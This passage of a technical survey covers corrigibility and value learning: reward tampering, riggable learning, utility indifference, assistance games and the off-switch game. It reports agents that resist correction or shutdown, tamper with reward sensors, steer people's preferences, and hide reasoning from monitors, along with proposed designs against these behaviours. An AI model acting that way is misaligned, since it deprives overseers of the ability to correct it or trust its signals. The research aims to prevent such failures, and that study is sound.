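One of the main reasons to keep a human involved is to correct the agent's utility function after the agent has found an unintended way to score well. But Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour affects what people tell it. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The simplest way to avoid this problem would be to finish learning before acting, but according to Arbital, systems should be able to query their users when they are uncertain, and an agent that learns from the answers has to mix learning with acting.

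*Reward function learning the learning process* accepts that any learning process involving human feedback is generally riggable, and suggests tolerating a little rigging in return for other benefits. A rough calculation shows when that might be reasonable. Suppose the agent can achieve $v_1$ if the first candidate is correct and $v_2$ if the second is, and that it can raise the probability of the first by $\delta$. Doing so gains it $\delta(v_1-v_2)$. For the child, a leading question that raises the probability of "banker" by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. If the careers were worth 10 and 9, the same question would be worth only 0.1, and a small downside to manipulation would deter it. The incentive is weak when people's answers are hard to shift or when the agent can do about equally well under every candidate. Neither condition seems safe to assume for a very capable agent with ambitious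 goals.

People's answers can depend on how someone collects them. Algorithms that learn from human comparisons assume some model of how a person's underlying utility function produces their stated preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) presents interfaces that steer people towards stating preferences in the way the algorithm assumes, without changing the underlying function. This use is benign and should make the evidence easier to interpret. But an agent that chose its own interface could also influence the evidence, with less benign aims.

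An uninfluenceable process can still be bad. "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. So is "do what the infant says", if the infant's answer is already settled, and so is a process that never learns anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function "uninformed" if it carries no information about either the environment or the true reward, such as a neural network with random initial settings and no human feedback. An agent with such a function pursues an essentially arbitrary goal, but it cannot rig the settings if they are fixed before it starts.

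A harder question is whether Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule out rigging. In an exchange recorded in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah argued that it is, in a suitable sense, because an agent that acts optimally under its prior over one fixed, unknown utility function cannot rig its learning relative to that prior. The reply was that some rules only look like a prior with updating. For example, an agent can completely rig the rule "Start at even odds on cake and death, and update on what the programmer says." The two positions are compatible because Shah was assuming that the unknown function really is outside the agent's control, and in that case the learning process is uninfluenceable.

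Even then, the agent could learn something terrible. In the post's example, a person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes people know and report their own utility functions has to find a function that explains both facts. One such function makes heroin good for this person if somebody has forced it on them first, and bad otherwise. An agent that thought this function likely enough could decide to force heroin on them without having rigged anything. Shah agreed that this is a real problem but attributed it to the prior and the update rule. The remedy is a better account of how behaviour reveals preferences, which a ban on rigging would not supply.

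### When the person changes as well

In the heroin example, there may also be no single utility function that is correct throughout, because the drug has changed what the person wants. The 2020 definitions don't cover that case well, since an uninfluenceable process needs a fact that doesn't change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change over time and let the agent's actions affect how it changes. They then ask which version of the person should judge each step.

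In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he hates the idea, so the first showing scores −100. Once he has changed, every further showing scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, converting him becomes the better choice from the third step on. If it scores the whole history by Bob's final preferences, converting him is optimal even when there is only one step. If it uses his initial preferences instead, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind.

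This complicates the advice to score futures by final beliefs. For the agent with the cake, final beliefs are better because they contain more evidence about a question whose answer was already settled. But Bob's final preferences contain no extra evidence about his original ones, and the system itself produced them. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training language models on people's judgements of their outputs resembles scoring by final preferences, because people give those judgements after reading the output. They link this to flattery and other attempts to win the reader over. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that any test based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by changing what they want.

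Evaluating outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't remove an agent's incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves those initial preferences. The assistant cannot influence its utility function, yet pursuing it changes the man it was meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many situations, it only allows the agent to do nothing.

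## Designs that remove the incentive to steer the learning

If a person's wishes stay fixed, a designer can do much to stop an agent from steering its own learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works through several designs in one small grid world. A robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the robot's reward function starts out wrong and gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user stands on the robot's shortest route and will correct the function if the robot comes past. Stepping on one floor tile reverses the sign of the reward for rocks, and stepping on another reverses it for diamonds. A robot that maximises its reward signal uses the tiles to make both rewards positive, then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

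Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most defences, such as a fence around the tiles, so they would rather build an agent that has no reason to step on the tiles.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that uses its reward signal only to learn the true utility function. In their model, the agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The principal looks at the state and issues a reward equal to its true utility. This reward passes through a sensor, which the agent may have corrupted, and the agent reads the result, $r$. The agent has a forecast $B$ of states and sensor readings, and a prior $C$ over candidate utility functions. When it reads $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every candidate that gives $s$ a different score. The value of an action is then an average, taken over the states and readings that $B$ forecasts, of the state's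 score under the agent's updated beliefs:

$$V(a)=E_B\Big[\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)\;\Big|\;a\Big].$$

The agent behaves just like a reward maximiser, although it looks like Dewey's value learner. Every candidate consistent with the evidence gives $s$ a score of exactly $r$, so the sum in brackets is $r$, and $V(a)$ is the expected sensor reading.

For example, a chess program might give a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0. If the program loses and sets its sensor to read 1, the reading rules out the first function and the loss counts as 1, so the program loses on purpose.

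Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is "consistency preserving" if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's forecast of the sensor reading matches what its beliefs about utility would predict:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

The chess program is certain that a rigged sensor will read 1, but it believes a lost game has only a 1/3 chance of being worth 1. Because these probabilities differ, the design forbids the program from rigging the sensor. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, or find the part of the agent's world model that represents it.

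Under this restriction, the agent's expected later belief in any candidate equals its present belief:

$$E_B\big[C(u\mid s,r)\,\big|\,s\big]=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(u,r\mid s)=C(u).$$

The first step uses $C$ in place of $B$. Each product is then the joint probability that $u$ is correct and that the reward is $r$, and adding these up over all rewards leaves the probability of $u$. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, derived here from a condition that the agent can check for itself. If we put the result back into the formula for $V(a)$, the sensor reading drops out:

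$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent gains nothing by corrupting a signal that no longer affects the value of its actions. For the chess program, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

The restriction removes the motive for tampering, but it doesn't block every case. Suppose the two utility functions are equally likely and an action would make the sensor swap 1 and −1. In a lost position, the program expects each reading half the time with or without the swap, so the action passes the test. If the program took that action, it would learn the opposite of the truth, though it would gain nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent without a motive won't tamper, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort. They acknowledge that the agent could still tamper by accident, or that someone else could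 tamper.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. There were ten candidate utility functions and seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and the agent could move straight to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only from consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. The simulation checks the algebra more than it tests the design, since the agent knew exactly what each sensor did.

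The main open problem is specifying the prior. $B$ and $C$ must agree wherever the sensor is honest. Otherwise honest actions also fail the test, and the agent may have no permitted actions left. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter solved a set of linear equations to derive $C$ from the agent's reward forecasts in two states they knew to be honest. The number of honest states needed is at least the number of candidates divided by the number of reward levels, so a realistic set of candidates could require a great many. A designer could instead derive $B$ from $C$, but this requires specifying how the sensor distorts the principal's reward in every state, and a designer who could do that could simply tell the agent to maximise the undistorted reward.

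The set of candidate utility functions can also cause trouble if it includes one that assigns high utility to high sensor readings for their own sake, because that function fits any reading and no evidence will ever count against it. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, which leaves out most of what makes learning while acting difficult.

### What the principal would have said

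Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the environment alone settles which utility function is correct. Suppose a new agent is told to maximise whatever utility function was in a certain envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the envelope contained then. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own note. But the instruction could also refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what somebody else would have written.

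To apply this to an evidence rule ρ, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible environment μ, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced, and which utility functions the evidence rule would then have selected:

$$\eta(u\mid\mu)=\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,\rho(u\mid h_m).$$

The agent's real actions do not appear in this formula. They can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change what would have happened under the default policy. The comparison agent in the career experiments uses this design, with going to the mother as its default policy.

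Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who come are adults, and the robot can tell from someone's looks whether they are an adult two times in three. Asking for ID loses it 1. A human checks one person in a hundred and, if the wristband decision was wrong, corrects it and fines the robot 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It would earn about 0.50 per person by giving wristbands only to people who look like adults, but 0.99 by giving them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

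Suppose the reward at the bar depends instead on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. That depends only on the customer's age, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the robot's reward, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Checking everybody's ID is the default policy here, and it would perform terribly, with an average score of −1 per person. That doesn't matter, because the robot never follows the default policy, which only has to produce good evidence.

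The agent has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the same process produces people's corrections in the real and imagined cases, though the calculation may take a lot of computation.

A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Suppose the default is to stay switched off, and the owner first thinks of a rule about vases when the robot breaks one. If the robot had been off, she would never have thought of the rule, so the robot has no reason to follow it. The robot may also have an incentive to learn more about what she would have said if it had stayed off. Everitt and colleagues point out that this incentive could lead an agent to interrogate people by force.

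### Compensating the agent for a change

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) named the general problem. It calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist one.

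Armstrong's answer was to make the AI indifferent to the intervention by adjusting its utility function. His 2015 paper extends this to an agent that will switch from one utility function, $u$, to another, $v$. At the moment of the switch, the agent's score becomes

$$v - E[v\mid\text{switch}] + E[u\mid\text{no switch}].$$

When the agent's utility function changes, the design subtracts the score the agent expects under the new function and adds the score it would have expected under the old one. Suppose the robot in the grid world expects to score 3 from rocks if nobody corrects it, and 2 from diamonds if the user does. After the correction, its score is its diamond score minus 2 plus 3, so it expects a total of 3. If the new function were easier to satisfy and the robot expected 10 from it, the design would subtract 10 instead of 2, and the expected total would still be 3. The robot therefore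 gains nothing by avoiding the user or seeking an easier goal.

Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues only $u$ until the switch and only $v$ afterwards. Before the switch, the $v$ terms cancel on average, so the agent maximises the last term by working towards $u$ as usual. After the switch, both expectations are fixed numbers, so the agent pursues only $v$. Armstrong defines "no switch" by passing the signal through a random device that almost always lets it through. The agent's compensation is what it would expect if the device permanently blocked the signal.

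An indifferent agent doesn't resist correction, but has no reason to help with it either. The robot will pass the user if that is the quickest way to the rocks, but it won't take a longer route to reach her. It might take apart the correction device if it needed the materials, or build helpers that nobody can correct.

An indifferent agent will also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. The robot would crush every diamond to reach the rocks a moment sooner, even if it knew that the user was about to ask for diamonds. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference, since an agent that looked after the diamonds would already be giving some weight to its next utility function.

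The amount of compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which an AI that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected to get after reaching the place where people can press the button. If it could get more by staying away from that place, it still has a reason to do so. The suggested alternative is to give the AI what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the AI would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation rule, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest leaving a small part of the later reward uncancelled to make the rule more stable.

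A related method requires human supervision in only a small fraction of cases. In the wristband example, the designer can count the robot's rewards only for the 1% of people whose ID a human checks. The robot knows that checks are rare, but it can't influence whom the human picks, and nothing it does in the unchecked cases affects its score. It therefore does best by acting as though the human will check everyone, so it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

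### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse their designs with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward it is maximising and each relevant fact about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove that there is one.

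For a reward maximiser, one path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function and on to tomorrow's reward. The robot takes this path when it steps on a tile. An old idea, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, with reward function $\Theta_k$, it maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

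Tomorrow's reward function then no longer directly affects any reward that the agent counts today. But today's action can still change tomorrow's reward function, which changes tomorrow's action and therefore the later states that the agent evaluates using today's function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the grid world, it avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. The cake-or-death agent that scored every future by its present beliefs refused a free answer for the same reason. Everitt and Hutter also rejected the simple design of averaging over present beliefs at every step, because over time it would lead an agent to avoid learning.

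The designer can remove the incentive to take the longer path by having the agent plan as if it would control all its later actions and its reward function would never change. This robot heads for the rocks by the shortest route, passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds, leaving the tiles alone. Because it plans on a false assumption, it may waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to push them out. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

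A standard learning algorithm may have one of these attitudes without anyone having chosen it. According to Everitt and colleagues, some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take future changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will always take the action that now looks best, may ignore them.

The result assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's own actions. These assumptions can fail. For example, if other agents could read its code, the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

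Everitt and colleagues also consider "direct learning", in which the agent has no stored reward function to tamper with. It treats the user's intended function as an unknown fact and what the user tells it as evidence about it. No action can change that fact, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. The robot goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it trusts her. But the designer has to specify how the user's statements depend on what she wants, and if that specification is wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

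### The same robot under each design

In the original grid world, the user stands in the robot's way, so we can't tell an agent that seeks to learn from one that is indifferent to learning. Suppose she instead stands to one side but can still walk over and correct the robot.

| Design | Goes out of its way to ask her? | Uses the tiles? | Accepts her correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | No | Yes | No, it changes the settings again |
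| Restricted value reinforcement learner | Unknown beyond a single step | No | Yes, as evidence |
| Counterfactual learner | Only if unsure what she would have said | No | Only if she would have made it under the default policy |
| Indifferent agent | No | No | Yes |
| Current reward function, expecting changes | No, it keeps away | No | No, it resists |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | No | No | Yes |
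| Direct learner | Yes, if it trusts her | No | Yes, if it finds the correction informative |

The agents that accept any correction have no interest in getting one, while those that want information decide for themselves what counts as information. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs in an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change that process. This agent seeks out the user's wishes and has no reason to stop her from replacing the process. If the learning starts to go wrong, she can substitute a rule that always returns the reward function currently stored in memory, and then edit that function directly.

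These designs don't stop the robot from feeding false observations to a reward function that it leaves intact. In another version of the grid world, the robot can stick pictures of diamonds over part of its camera. Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, and they identify a further risk, which is that training can change how the model represents the world. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the numbers. A reward function that uses the pair would then favour the opposite outcome. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop its model from changing, much as the rock collector avoids the user. The solution is again to have the agent plan as if its model will stay the same.

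### Accepting updates and screening them

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a different approach from compensation. In its example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off to the side disables such requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse a request, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it loops back to trigger more requests.

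Hudson first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty. Pressing the button then only wastes time, because refusing achieves the same thing. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing requests is worth 10, and pressing the button first is worth 9. Hudson then defines a new goal that rewards each action as soon as the agent chooses it. The reward is what the action would have been worth if the agent refused all requests, plus a small bonus if the agent agrees to accept them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting requests earns 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent receives its reward before it finds out whether a request will come, so it has no reason to prevent or cause one.

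Hudson proves that this works for any goal that assigns no value to its own survival, and that the agent performs as well as before until the first request arrives. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. The method also requires good estimates of what would happen if the agent refused a request, even though it never refuses. If the agent could destroy the channel for requests without giving anything up, the new goal wouldn't discourage it from doing so, so Hudson advises ensuring that the agent would have to give up at least a little to disrupt the channel. In grid-world experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, while the transformed goal produced agents that accepted them. Hudson also tested language models by giving them the new goal only in their instructions, and they then hid their reasoning far less often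 from a monitor that could shut them down.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a working algorithm. When the agent receives a reward that differs from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. The agent then scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. If the estimate of each policy's true value is never off by more than ε, keeping an experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most 2ε, and the agent never rejects an experience that would have made the policy better by more than 2ε. These limits apply to one decision at a time, so small losses could still add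 up.

The algorithm was tested on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In one grid world, diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch makes rocks appear to earn 10. Ordinary agents exploited such loopholes, whereas the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Screening made training the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step was unreliable, because its estimate of value already favoured the loophole by the time its behaviour changed.

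Much of the protection came from the agents' early training, which used experience that did not include the loophole. Without that experience, they did no better than ordinary agents. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and froze the reward estimate after this early training, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening helped where the frozen estimate contained errors. In one such task, the agent could take a short cut through a forbidden cell, which carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Without screening, the agent learned to use the short cut.

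This agent judges new experience by its current values, as the rock collector that avoids its user does. If it had started out valuing rocks, it would discard an experience that taught it to collect diamonds, because that lesson would lower its score by those values. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. The method therefore suits a designer who trusts what the agent has already learned more than what it will experience next.

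## Learning a utility function that belongs to someone else

If a designer has little reason to trust what an agent has already learned, the agent has to keep learning from its principal. So far the principal has mostly been a source of data, someone who presses a button, answers a question or corrects the agent. But principals also want their agents to succeed, and they can choose what to show them. The principal and agent are then players in a game, where the value parameter θ is a fact about the principal that the agent has to infer from what the principal does and says.

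### Two players and one payoff

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) find two flaws in letting a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would break this assumption, because explaining the steps and showing the robot where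 the spare supplies are takes longer than just making the coffee.

Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment. At the start, chance draws a state $s_0$ and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and observe each other's choice. They receive the same reward, so both want to maximise

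$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The shared payoff gives the robot a reason to ask, as the household helper did when it didn't know whether to make tea or coffee, and it gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose the two players make office supplies, and θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, and a human who ignored the robot would make two of them, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would conclude that she preferred staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which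 is 4.1 more.

When both players reason this way, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was only working efficiently, and not trying to teach, would expect this only at 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator chose an informative route instead, the robot estimated the reward function better and earned a higher reward. The experiment shows that teaching helps the robot, but it doesn't show that people teach well, because an algorithm produced both sets of demonstrations.

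Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard when each player has private information. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so the problem reduces to a single POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state. But this reduction assumes that the players can agree on both policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Building houses in Minecraft

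For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

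PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Even after several adjustments, the assistant trained with PPO built only about 7% of the house. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that with this change the task is no longer an assistance game, and that the reward could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

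Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block the person wants in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search through possible futures uses both predictions to choose an action. Working with a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 80%, compared with 71% for the person alone, and the person's building actions fell from 200 to 158.

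Training the assistant required a model of how people build. The researchers recorded five people in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. Models that only maximised reward worked much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. A model that only imitated people predicted them well, but its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. A model that combined imitation with planning built 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation model.

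In a final study, participants built the same house alone, with a trained assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate expert helpers. With the new assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the rest.

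### What an algorithm can guarantee

These results come with no guarantee for other games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler setting. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds. Both then observe a shared reward between 0 and 1. In the original game, θ never changes and the robot may never see the reward.

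The human and the assistant have to develop a code in which each human action stands for a request. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ possible pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a set of signals, each paired with a response. For any preference, the human picks the signal whose response suits her best. Adding a signal helps less when the set already contains many good ones, and good approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

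The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues earn at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. If the players agree on a codebook before they start, the shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over a million rounds is about 32,000 without a codebook and 1,000 with one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same.

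According to the proof, the human should rarely change how she signals, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. This seems like sensible advice for people too, but the guarantee holds only if the human follows her half of the algorithm. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what the person wants.

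### Separating preferences from mistakes

In the Minecraft study, the researchers chose each house and showed participants its plan, so they knew what each participant was trying to build and could recognise mistakes. Outside the laboratory, people's behaviour reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and nobody has a plan to compare it with.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

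Suppose a man takes sugar in his tea every day, but one morning he puts in salt. We would say that he wanted sugar and picked up the wrong jar. Three other explanations fit just as well:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, including putting in the salt, and he never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and he always chooses the worst available action.

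Further observation can't help the observer choose between the four explanations, because they all make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the man's whole policy, which is what he would do in every situation.

When several theories fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour must contain enough information to generate his policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three odd explanations. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than these three. The ordinary explanation must also state which of his actions were mistakes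 and how bad each one was.

The claim that this extra information is large is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human judgements of rationality are intricate and variable. For example, people disagree about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A second result, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both signs reversed, and reversing them takes almost no code. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

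### Assumptions that would separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the missing piece is a "normative assumption", a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as nearly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish, so they must share such assumptions.

The most common assumption is noisy rationality. It says that people choose better options more often, and that they seldom make costly mistakes. If tea is worth $d$ more than coffee to someone, the probability that they choose tea is

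$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\beta}},$$

where β measures how noisy their choices are. If they choose tea eight times in ten, then $d = \beta \ln 4$, or about 1.4β. This rules out the theory that they want coffee and usually ask for the wrong drink. It doesn't reveal how strong the preference is, because a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same choices as a weak one with little noise.

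The noisy-rationality model fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Under this model, someone who means to get up at six but stays in bed every morning appears to want to stay in bed. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and inferred them together with the preferences. This works for the biases the designer thought to include.

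Another approach is to learn the planner from people whose goals are known and then use it to interpret people whose goals are not. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt that started from noisy rationality and adjusted the planner to fit systematic errors. Laidlaw and colleagues' model of human builders is a later and much larger example, and its success with new houses is encouraging. The normative assumption is now that people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings. That seems reasonable when both settings involve building Minecraft houses, but it is much less safe when the planner is learned from placing blocks and applied to choosing a career, where nobody can give the participants a plan.

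Some apparent mistakes may come from the way researchers ask people about their preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and an agent will then take her for irrational.

### The off-switch game

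How much an agent trusts its principal's choices also affects whether it will let the principal stop it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

A robot is considering an act whose utility to a human is $U$. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows the value of $U$ and chooses well, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting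 is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore waits and does not disable its off switch, even though it thinks the act is probably good.

For any beliefs about $U$, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is Good's inequality again. The human's decision is a free observation from which the robot learns whether $U$ is positive, and using it can't lower the robot's expected utility. The result depends on her decision being connected to $U$. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the act was worth, the robot would never gain by waiting to see whether lightning struck before it acted.

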